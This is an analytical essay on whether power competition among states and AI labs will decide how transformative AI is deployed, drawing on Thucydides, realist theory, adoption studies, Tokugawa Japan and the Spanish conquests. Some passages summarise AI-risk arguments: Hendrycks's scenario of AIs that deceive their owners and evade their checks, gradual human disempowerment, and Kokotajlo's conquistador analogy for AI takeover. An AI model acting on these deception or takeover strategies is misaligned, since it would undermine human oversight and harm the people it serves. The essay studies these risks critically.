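# Will Geopolitical Competition and the Law of the Stronger Decide How Transformative AI Is Deployed?

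## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Many people who expect it also expect power, more than principle or law, to decide how it is deployed. They think the country or company with the best systems will impose terms on everyone else. Donald Trump's version of this view, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Because every competitor can foresee this outcome, they expect each one to hurry, skimp on safety and deploy its systems early for fear of finishing second.

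The law of the stronger, the idea that relative power determines outcomes rather than justice or agreement when no authority stands above the parties, is much older than AI.

### The Athenians at Melos

The classic statement of the law of the stronger comes from Thucydides, in *The Melian-Athenian Dialogue*, part of his history of the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC Athens and its allies sent thirty-eight ships and about three thousand soldiers to Melos, a small Aegean island that Spartans had settled. The Melians had refused to join the Athenian empire. They stayed neutral at first, but turned hostile after the Athenians plundered their land. Before attacking, the Athenian generals sent envoys to propose that the Melians submit, pay tribute, and keep their island. Thucydides presents the talks as a dramatic dialogue rather than a transcript, so they show how one sharp contemporary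 understood empire.

The Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice, which they said comes up only between parties of equal power; otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". So the Melians appealed to Athens' own interests. They said that appeals to fairness protect everybody, and that Athens might need that protection one day, since its fall would invite terrible revenge. Crushing a neutral would also turn every other neutral into an enemy. The envoys answered that they worried about islanders, not neutrals on the mainland, and that sparing one small island would look like weakness to the cities Athens already ruled. The Melians then put their hopes in luck in war, the favour of the gods, and rescue by the Spartans, who would be ashamed to desert their kin. The Athenians replied that gods and men rule wherever they can, that Athens had not made that law,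 and that the Melians would follow it too if they had the power. They added that the Spartans would not risk crossing a sea that Athens controlled.

The Melians refused to submit. Athens laid siege, and the town surrendered the following winter. The Athenians killed the men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and sent five hundred colonists to take over the land.

Retellings often leave out what happened eleven years later, when the Athenians were in the Melians' place. Xenophon, in *Hellenica*, describes the night in 405 BC when news reached Athens of a crushing defeat at sea. Nobody slept. The Athenians mourned their dead, but mourned more for themselves, because they expected to be treated as they had treated the Melians and many others. Lysander, the Spartan commander, gathered the Melians he could find and gave them back their island. While Athens starved under siege,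 Corinth and Thebes urged Sparta to destroy the city. The Spartans said they would not enslave a Greek city that had done great service in the wars against Persia. They demanded instead that Athens pull down its long walls and the walls of its port, surrender all but twelve ships, take back its exiles and follow Sparta's lead in war.

In both cases the stronger side dictated the terms, but its strength did not determine what they were. Sparta could have done to Athens what Athens did to Melos, and it chose something milder. Xenophon reports the Spartans' stated reason, though they may have had more self-interested ones. People who quote the envoys' maxim also tend to omit its condition that the parties be unequal. The Athenians themselves said that justice does come into question between equals. Much of the argument about AI therefore depends on whether AI will make the parties unequal, and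 by how much.

### Whether the strong prevail, and whether they ought to

The envoys said that the strong rule, without claiming that they should. Two characters in Plato's dialogues addressed whether the strong should rule, each in a different way.

Thrasymachus, in the *Republic*, declares that "Justice is nothing other than the advantage of the stronger". He explains that each regime writes laws that suit itself and then calls obedience just. *Callicles and Thrasymachus*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interprets this as debunking justice rather than redefining it, since people who behave justly end up serving whoever wrote the rules. Callicles, in the *Gorgias*, proposes a replacement, which is justice by nature. He argues that it can be seen among animals and among states, where convention has no hold. There the strong take more than the weak, and he concludes that it is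 right that they should.

Many philosophers since David Hume have denied that we can infer what ought to happen solely from what does happen, and Callicles' argument depends on that inference. His evidence is also weak, because his examples of the strong claiming their due are the Persian invasions of Greece and Scythia, both notorious failures.

Rousseau made a different argument against a right of the strongest in *The Social Contract* (1762). If force makes right, he argued, the right passes to whoever becomes stronger, and anyone who can safely disobey may do so. Such a right adds nothing to force, because it ends when the force does. A robber with a pistol can compel a traveller to hand over his purse, but the traveller has no duty to give it up if he can keep it.

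Rousseau also observed that the strongest man is never strong enough to stay master forever unless he turns his strength into right and other people's obedience into duty. This practical point about power matters more here because, if it holds for AI, even a ruthless leader would have a selfish reason to want consent.

This question is about who will decide how people use AI, not who should. Someone can expect the strong to dictate its use and still think that would be a disaster. Proving that the strong have no right to dictate helps a weaker country only if the proof changes what somebody does.

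### Anarchy, and what scholars think follows from it

Countries have no central authority above them, the way courts and police are above the parties to a dispute within a country. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, which does not necessarily mean chaos (Dunne and Schmidt, 2014).

Anarchy causes problems even among states that want no conflict. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can trap a stag only if they all hold their posts, and each prefers stag to rabbit. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. So a hunter who suspects that another will leave has a reason to leave first, and voicing the suspicion makes matters worse. Similarly, every state may prefer that all disarm, yet none dares to disarm alone.

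States also face the security dilemma, a problem the hunters do not have. Steps that one state takes for its own safety often make others less safe and provoke a response. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but a navy built for protection can also be used to attack. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, and that fleet could also raid other countries' coasts, cut off their trade and isolate their colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be a weapon aimed at them. Jervis agreed that the German navy was an anti-British instrument, but he thought the British often overlooked how their own fleet looked to Germany.

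Rendall and colleagues think AI could create an intense security dilemma. Some writers argue that whoever first built AI far beyond human ability could take over the world, and even the possibility is enough to frighten a rival. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles and planes, so two sides may reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead.

Jervis also asked why, given all this, "are we not all dead?" Part of his answer was that states are much harder to kill than people. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, and its restraint makes others feel safer. The worry is that AI might leave states unable to survive being cheated.

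Scholars disagree about how much follows from anarchy. Offensive realists, the best known of whom is John Mearsheimer, think no state feels it has enough power while others have a lot. So they think each state keeps trying to enlarge its share, and any state that gets the chance seeks hegemony, meaning military power that no one within reach can challenge. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* treats this as a key disagreement between Mearsheimer and the defensive realists. Mearsheimer still holds this view in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), which covers 226 years of great-power competition. A magazine summary with the same title in India's World quotes his conclusion that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete".

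Defensive realists, most notably Kenneth Waltz, agree that states must look after themselves, but they think that states mainly want security and that a state which grabs too much power frightens others into allying against it. Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that even nuclear weapons had changed only how states protect themselves and had not ended anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. By that standard, a powerful new weapon is not enough to change international politics; only such an authority would. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could produce one, if it gave a single state a large enough advantage to replace anarchy with hierarchy.

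Liberal institutionalists accept that there is no world government but think states can still cooperate. They argue that treaties, inspections and repeated dealings let each side see what the others are doing, and that a state that cheats will lose partners later. Waltz spent much of his article disputing this view, along with the hopes that democracy and trade would bring peace. He granted that democracies rarely fight one another, but thought the good character of a government was "a brittle basis of peace".

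### What counts as transformative AI, and as deployment

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while two related terms describe what an AI can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive work as well as capable humans, and superintelligence would far exceed humans in nearly all of it. Rendall and colleagues think AGI could have consequences as great as the Industrial Revolution's, or greater. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose answers gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that estimated arrival dates for AGI have become much earlier in recent years. They also report the sceptics' reply that a brilliant idea still has to get through procurement and production before it changes anything.

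So an AI system's effect depends on how widely people use it as well as on its ability. A system well short of AGI might transform an economy if everybody used it, while AGI would transform very little if its makers kept it in the laboratory.

Deployment connects the two. It covers decisions about when to release a system, to whom, for which uses, under whose control and with what safeguards. A company that uses an unreleased model for its own research has, in one sense, deployed it. A government that takes a model already on sale and connects it to weapons is making a new deployment decision.

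Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes how Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, even while US forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran. The dispute was about how the model could be used and who gets to decide that, not about how capable it was or when to release it. Segal thinks it is still an open question whether firms or the state should govern AI, so "the stronger" may be hard to identify even inside one country.

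Two contests over AI are under way in late 2026, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls them "barely controlled" races. The two countries agreed in September to open a dialogue on AI. Segal's figures, now more than a year old, gave the United States about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance (roughly, the computing power available for training and running AI) and China 15%. The companies are the frontier labs, which build the most capable models, and Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation. Private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on nondefense AI research was some $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence,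 so the word "race" may describe the United States better than China.

### Four claims inside one

Anyone who expects power to decide how people use AI is usually relying on four separate claims:

- Competition selects what spreads. Others copy whatever helps a state or company win, and those who decline to adopt it shrink or disappear. The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls his version of this thesis military-economic adaptationism.
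- A side with an edge in technology or organisation can conquer a side without one.
- A lead in AI would become dominance. In its strongest form this means a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
- Racing lowers safety. Competitors in a hurry spend less on making their systems safe than they would if nobody were chasing them.

Each of these claims can be true while another is false, though people tend to accept or reject them together. Melos, for instance, is evidence about conquest and little else. Athens had more ships and more soldiers, and nothing in the episode shows Athenian institutions spreading because they worked better. Selection can also happen without conquest, as when a company drives a rival out of business or a state copies a neighbour's factories.

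Even if better-armed states have often conquered weaker ones, a lead in AI might not bring dominance, because it might not be the kind of advantage that made those conquests possible. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or build a perfect missile defence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who replies that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others they cite expect spies to wipe out any lead before its holder can use it. If these doubters are right, past conquests are a poor guide to what an AI leader could do.

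Racing can lower safety even if a lead would not bring dominance, because believing that it would is enough to start a race. A government that thinks second place means subjection will cut the same corners whether or not it is right. A race based on a mistaken belief may be the worst case, since everyone would bear the risks of pursuing an advantage that does not exist. If a lead would bring dominance, safety still need not suffer. A country far enough ahead might use some of its lead to take its time over safety, and competitors who all feared their own systems might be careful for their own sake.

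Racing could also undermine the law of the stronger, because the state or company that won might not get to decide how AI is deployed. If competitors cut safety far enough, the result could be loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence outside human control might itself end up at the top of the international hierarchy.

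## How competition selects technologies and institutions

Dafoe set out military-economic adaptationism in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society follows. Scholars mostly use that label to dismiss one another. Dafoe thought the determinists were partly right, and he proposed selection by competition as the mechanism.

Societies differ in their technologies, and in the laws, armies, schools and firms through which they use them. Some of these arrangements help societies win more wars or earn more money than others, and the societies that lose out copy the winners, shrink or disappear. If this competition goes on for long enough, fewer and fewer kinds of arrangement remain, whatever the people living under them would have preferred.

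The modern state may itself be a product of this process. In late medieval Europe, territorial states (kingdoms with fixed borders) competed with city-states and leagues of trading towns. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that the territorial states had an advantage. They standardised weights and measures, for example, and a better-ordered economy went with a greater capacity to wage war.

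Dafoe limits the claim, mainly to large scales of analysis. Historians who study one invention closely usually find that accident, fashion and politics shaped it, and that it could have turned out differently. Dafoe accepts this, but thinks the same history can look much less contingent at a larger scale. For example, a minister's personal connections may determine which rifle an army buys, but it is much harder to imagine a great power in 1900 whose army had no rifles.

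The thesis is about many societies over a long time, so it is little help in predicting what one government will do in the next five years. It also holds only if rivals can hurt or outgrow one another and differences in performance are large enough to outweigh luck. Anyone who applies it to AI has to show that these conditions hold over years or decades, although most of the historical examples took centuries.

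### One aggressor, or one cheat

Andrew Bard Schmookler's book *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984) makes the argument through a story. Several tribes live within reach of one another, and they can have peace only if all of them choose it. If one chooses conquest, it may wipe out a peaceful neighbour, defeat it and put its people to work, or drive it out of reach and take its land. The neighbour may also fight back successfully, but only by becoming more like the aggressor. Schmookler argues that the aggressor's way of life spreads in every case, and that any one tribe can therefore force all the others to care about power.

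The list leaves out alliances. Several peaceful tribes might defeat the aggressor together while each stays fairly peaceful, which is roughly what defensive realists expect of states. Schmookler could answer that even allies need weapons. But they need fewer, and how many they need greatly affects how they live.

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes a competitive trap that can arise without an aggressor. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if nobody filters it, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches his off, he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while everyone else earns $699. The others notice and do the same, until the lake is polluted and nobody makes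 a profit.

Alexander names the trap after Moloch, the god to whom people in the Bible sacrificed their children. Competitors give up something they value for an advantage, and the advantage vanishes once everybody has made the same sacrifice. He argued that the world is not already much worse because people often have resources to spare, physical limits constrain what competitors can do, firms and politicians have to please customers and voters, and people can coordinate. A government can fine any farmer who switches off a filter, but states, like Schmookler's tribes, have no government above them to do that.

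### Why competitors might hand decisions to AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the same reasoning to AI systems. Natural selection needs variation, traits that carry over from one generation to the next, and some variants that spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI will meet all three conditions. Companies will adapt AI agents to many different jobs, developers will build new systems by modifying old ones, and customers will buy the ones that get results.

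He expects selection to favour traits that nobody would ask for. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its AI not to get caught. The two systems behave alike most of the time, but the competitor's AI does better on the occasions when breaking the law is profitable and nobody is looking. Over time, more companies use systems like it. Biological evolution usually takes hundreds or thousands of years to change a population noticeably, but AI developers could produce new generations far faster.

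Hendrycks calls the winning systems selfish, meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. The word need not imply a motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 restatement of the argument, defines selfish traits by their effect, which is to expand AI's influence at humans' expense. The paper therefore counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent successors that are harder to understand, since this reduces human control.

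The weak point in this argument is that people currently do the selecting, and they can reward honesty as well as profit. Breeders have shaped sheep for thousands of years without making them cunning. Hendrycks replies that people will stop checking. In his scenario, after months or years without a mistake, a company drops its reviews to save money and starts giving its AI vague goals, access to bank accounts and power over staff. A system that deceives its owners can then spread because they cannot detect the deception. Whether this happens depends on how well people can inspect AI systems and how much they will pay to do so. Neither can be determined from the theory of natural selection. Hendrycks describes his scenario as hypothetical and speculative, and he proposes remedies, including limits on what AI agents may do and institutions that encourage cooperation.

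*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI is selfish. Economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, an organisation that insists on using people will fall behind one that does not. A board that takes a week over every decision loses business to a rival whose AI takes a minute. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it. But people lose some of the influence they have through their wages, votes and ability to strike or refuse orders, and institutions have less reason to look after them.

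Oil states offer a rough comparison. A government that lives on oil revenue can need less from its citizens, and many such governments have been repressive. Norway is an exception, but its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. This suggests that people who secure their rights and their share of the wealth before AI replaces their labour would be much better placed to keep them.

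### How strong the pressure is

These arguments are all about the direction in which competition pushes. The strength of the push matters just as much, and for economic competition it is simple to calculate. If one economy grows at a rate *g* each year and another at a slower rate *h*, the ratio of their sizes doubles after ln 2 / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)) years. The table assumes that the two economies start out the same size.

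| Faster economy | Slower economy | Years until the ratio doubles | Ratio after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 71 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 3% | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 3% | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 3% | 3.0 | 10.3 |

Selection is slow when one country's economy grows 3% a year and its rival's grows 2%. If they start at the same size, the slower one takes about 70 years to become half the size of the other. In that time it can change its policies repeatedly or copy its rival's, and the rival may waste its lead on a war. A society can therefore give up some growth for other goals for a generation without much danger.

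The case in the second row has already happened. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for about three decades after 1978, while the American economy grew by a little under 3%. China went from a poor country to the main rival of the United States.

No large economy has kept up the growth rates in the last two rows. But if AI could do most work, including research, and some countries used it freely while others held back, gaps this large would be conceivable. A country that banned a kind of AI after one election might have an economy a quarter the size of its rival's before it had held three more elections. Countries would also have less time to learn from mistakes. If an arrangement brings fast growth for five years and disaster after thirty, its faults would normally show before everybody had copied it, but at these speeds they might not.

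The effect could be weaker for two reasons. First, the table assumes that the gap persists, but a laggard that can buy or copy the technology would close it. Second, an economic gap eliminates a society only if the larger side uses its advantage to coerce the smaller one. Canada remains independent even though it shares a land border with an economy more than ten times the size of its own.

### Whether rivalry speeds up adoption

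If Dafoe is right, governments should take up new technology faster when rivalry between states is more intense. Milner and Solstad tested this in *Technological Change and the International System*, using data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and technology, they measured yearly growth in units per person, such as kilometres of railway or number of telephones. They stopped counting a technology when its heaviest user began to abandon it, so that a country that sent fewer telegrams once it had telephones would not appear to be falling behind. This left more than 80,000 observations.

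They measured rivalry by how evenly states share power. A standard index gives each state's average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. Milner and Solstad combined the shares into a measure of concentration:

√[(Σ share² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

Here *n* is the number of states. The measure is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power, and it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 over the period. The idea is that when power is spread more evenly, more governments face a rival that might beat them, so they have more reason to overrule the landowners, firms and workers whom a new technology would hurt.

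The results fit the theory. When concentration fell from 0.28 to 0.24, a drop of one standard deviation, the expected rate of adoption rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year, or about 31% faster. This effect was larger than those of civil war, interstate war or a similar-sized change in how democratic a country was. When Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which do little to help a country resist invasion, the relationship became about 20% stronger. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

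Sweden shows how the pressure might work. For more than 25 years its parliament rejected state funding for railways. Private attempts failed, large landowners feared that industry would weaken their political position, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, with Britain and France soon set against Russia. Parliament met the following month and before long agreed to large public investment in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared them to fortifications. By the early 1870s they took almost 15% of government revenue. Swedes had long known that trains could carry troops, so the new factor was their greater worry about defence.

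This is good evidence that fear of rivals can overcome resistance at home, but the 31% is less certain than it looks. Milner and Solstad admit that power and technology are hard to separate, since a country with more technology usually has more power. They got similar results when they removed steel and energy from the index, which reduces this concern. But concentration has a single value for the whole world each year, so the 80,000 observations include only 188 yearly values of it, with few large swings. When they averaged each year's figures across the world and took the spread of democracy into account, the estimated effect of concentration fell by more than a third. In the years before Sweden's decision, concentration had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation, so the war probably did more to persuade parliament than any gradual shift in the balance of power.

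The study also supports only part of Dafoe's thesis. It shows that governments copied useful technology under pressure, but not that those that failed to copy it disappeared.

If AI concentrates power in the United States and China, as many people expect, Milner and Solstad's theory implies that the pressure on most other countries should fall, because they would have no hope of catching up. It would also be easier for the two leaders to cooperate in keeping the technology from others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Competition between the two could therefore end in joint control of AI, which would do little to reassure other countries.

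### The slow effects of electricity

Governments can take decades to make good use of a technology, even one they badly want. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) examines general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving, have many different uses, and deliver their full benefits only after people have changed many other things to suit them. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. Owners gained much more by giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the factory. Industry had its first dynamo in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

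Armed forces were also slow to adopt electrical technology. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphy by 1900. Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board. Radar, one of the most important military uses of electricity, arrived in time for the Second World War.

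Hardly anyone foresaw electricity's military uses. Popular writers and inventors expected death rays and machines that could kill an army at the flick of a switch. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, was one of the best-informed people in the world on the subject, yet in 1904 he wrote that radio had no military use. Electricity instead brought better communication, better aiming, and factories that could turn out aircraft by the tens of thousands.

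Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies favour countries with a broad civilian industry to draw on. They compare Britain with Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, had too few engineers and depended on foreign suppliers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had twenty-five telephones. The Germans could listen to Russian orders, and they captured 100,000 men.

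To check whether Russia was simply backward, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a narrower technology that needed fewer specialists. Russia came much closer to Britain there, with eighteen diesel-electric boats before the war, some as good as any abroad. The comparison covers only two countries and two technologies, and Ding and Dafoe accept that one case provides limited evidence.

They suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its greatest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that countries may now adopt technologies faster. American forces have already used Claude in operations against Iran, but early use is compatible with a long delay. The French used electric searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870 and 1871, decades before electricity had its full effects. A better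 reason to expect a shorter delay is that AI, unlike electricity, can do some of the adapting itself, such as writing software and training staff.

Paul Scharre, an American expert on military AI, also emphasises adoption. He thinks the United States and China are competing over whose organisations can learn to use AI. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he rejected the claim that they are in a spending arms race, since AI makes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget. If he is right, selection may favour a country with many competent engineers and flexible institutions over one whose best laboratory is a year ahead.

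### The guns of Tokugawa Japan

Some societies have gone without technologies that look irresistible. The essay *No True Scotland* discusses a collection of such cases from premodern societies and takes them as a sign that more paths were viable than people assume. It also considers the objection that the cases may have little bearing on modern times.

Japan is the best-known case of a country that turned away from a weapon it already had. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how the country then largely went back to the sword. The Tokugawa government, which took control in the early 1600s, limited gunmaking to licensed workshops and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Later historians have objected that "giving up" is too strong, because lords kept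 their gunners and farmers kept guns to protect crops from animals. But Japan did reduce the role of guns in war, and its guns changed little for two centuries while European ones improved.

The Tokugawa could do this with little risk. Their victory had ended the civil wars, and Japan was no longer in anarchy because they could enforce restraint on the other lords. After they crushed a rebellion in 1638, the country had no major war for more than two hundred years. The sea protected it, the government tightly restricted contact with foreigners, and foreign powers put little pressure on it. Guns also threatened the position of the samurai, the warrior class on whom the regime rested.

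That changed in 1853, when an American squadron that included steam warships arrived under Matthew Perry to demand that Japan open its ports. In the 1860s Western ships bombarded two Japanese domains. In 1868 reformers overthrew the Tokugawa in the name of the Meiji emperor and began copying the West. They abolished the lords' domains in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873, and forbade the samurai to wear their swords in public in 1876. In 1905 Japan won a war against Russia.

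Japan is close to the best example of military-economic adaptationism. Within about two decades, foreign pressure changed its weapons, and with them its tax system, army and class structure. But the Tokugawa system had lasted more than 250 years, so a society with weak rivals can keep uncompetitive institutions for a very long time. Japan also escaped the conquest that many other societies suffered, because it still had time to copy its rivals after the danger became obvious. A country that held back from AI would need to know whether it would have time to do the same.

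### Biological weapons

Tokugawa Japan had little foreign competition, but the United States gave up an entire class of weapon during the Cold War. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned these weapons for every country that joined but had no inspection system.

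The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then cheated on a huge scale. It expanded its programme in the 1970s, eventually employing tens of thousands of people, and worked on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped to run it, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that Soviet officials had never believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

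In Schmookler's parable, one such cheat forces everyone else to copy it or be destroyed. Here the Soviet Union gained almost nothing by cheating, and the United States lost no ground by keeping its word. The United States did not restart its offensive programme, partly because it did not know how much the Soviets were doing. But that ignorance would not have protected it if the weapons had been decisive. Germ weapons are slow, depend on the weather, and may infect the side that uses them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers could reasonably conclude that biological weapons added little to American power and might give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten it.

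Selection was weak in both cases where restraint survived, in one because Japan had few dangerous rivals and in the other because the weapon offered little advantage. There is evidence for this besides the restraint itself, such as Japan's long peace and the American nuclear arsenal, so the explanation is not circular. But two cases cannot show that restraint never survives strong pressure. Weak selection also did not guarantee restraint. The Soviet Union spent heavily on the same poor weapon, so American restraint still depended on a good decision in Washington.

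AI as a whole looks much more like electricity than like anthrax. Countries that gave up biological weapons kept their vaccines and antibiotics, because germ warfare was only one use of microbiology. A country that gave up AI altogether would lose economic growth every year, and might end up as outmatched by foreign militaries as Japan was in 1853. Refusing a particular use, such as letting AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, might sacrifice very little and could even make the country safer, so countries face much less competitive pressure over that kind of choice.

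## What the European conquests show and do not show

Japan saw the danger in 1853 and still had time to copy its rivals, but the Aztec and Inca empires did not. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses their fall, and Portugal's seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean, to argue that a small force can take over something far larger than itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, was thinking about an AI system that turns on people, but the same history matters to anyone who expects one country to dominate the others with AI. He admitted that he was no historian, and he read several histories to check the essay after it attracted a lot of attention.

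### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He meant to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people, though he had no permission to do so. On the way inland he fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, let him into Tenochtitlan, an island capital of more than 200,000 people. Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. The Spanish governor of Cuba then sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast with most of his men, beat the newcomers and recruited the survivors.

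While Cortés was away, his men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. In the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. Moctezuma died during the uprising. Kokotajlo says the Spaniards murdered him, though Spanish chroniclers blamed his own subjects. Cortés took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city at odds with the Aztecs, and gathered a much larger army. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. They defeated an Aztec force of between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors.

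In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire, which was bigger still, with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro promised that he came in peace, then ambushed Atahualpa at their meeting and killed his retinue. Atahualpa's army stayed back, probably for fear of getting him killed. Pizarro gave orders through his captive for months, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals. Manco Inca, one of the puppet emperors the Spaniards installed, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and they did not fully control the region until 1572.

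In 1506, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque helped his king plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder than he did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and spices kept reaching Egypt by that route, so Kokotajlo somewhat overstates Afonso's success when he writes that Afonso had completed the plan by that year.

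### What Kokotajlo inferred

Kokotajlo was answering a view he attributed to Katja Grace, a colleague at AI Impacts, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, among others. On this view, nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. A would-be conqueror must either start out as something like the United States or China or outgrow everyone else for a while. An AI system in a laboratory has hardly any money or weapons, so it would need almost magical technology to make up the difference.

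Kokotajlo concluded from the conquests that a small group with a moderate edge in technology and strategy can occasionally take over without first outweighing the rest of the world, even if it knows little about its opponents at the start and its members are quarrelling. In a talk later in 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he explained this by describing military takeover as a diplomatic process. A conqueror persuades people to obey by looking like the ruler everyone else will end up obeying, and by beating rivals one at a time. Each victory brings in allies for the next fight. If this is right, it is a mistake to compare the army a conqueror starts with to all the armies that might oppose it.

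Kokotajlo did not think weapons alone explained the result. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. He suggested that they lacked the Spaniards' experience of conquering strangers. Spain had already taken the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, and Pizarro learned from Cortés.

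This is a claim about what can happen, so one sound example would prove it. To estimate how likely such a takeover is, we also have to count the failed attempts.

### Lucky cases, smallpox and civil war

Kokotajlo expected critics to accuse him of cherry-picking. He replied that three such conquerors coming from one small corner of Europe within about thirty years can hardly be a coincidence. He added that Spain took the two largest empires in the Americas at the first attempt. He had also never heard of Afonso until he predicted a third case must exist and went looking for one.

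That prediction was easy, since he was looking for a success. Failures are also easy to find. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four members of his expedition reached Mexico, eight years later. Chinese fleets drove off the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522. Kokotajlo himself guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

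The most serious objection to the essay came from Matthew Barnett, who argued that smallpox and other infections from Europe had brought down both American empires, and that technology and strategy had little to do with it. Before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic killed the Inca emperor and his heir, and their deaths set off the civil war that Atahualpa won. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor.

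Kokotajlo answered that if disease destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, a force that had faced an empire 10,000 times its size would still face one 1,000 times its size. Barnett thought this missed the main effect, which is that when that many people die, including rulers and commanders, the survivors can no longer organise, and the society loses far more than 90% of its strength. Kokotajlo replied that the first epidemics probably killed closer to half the population, and that the Black Death killed a similar share of Europeans without letting small bands of adventurers take over.

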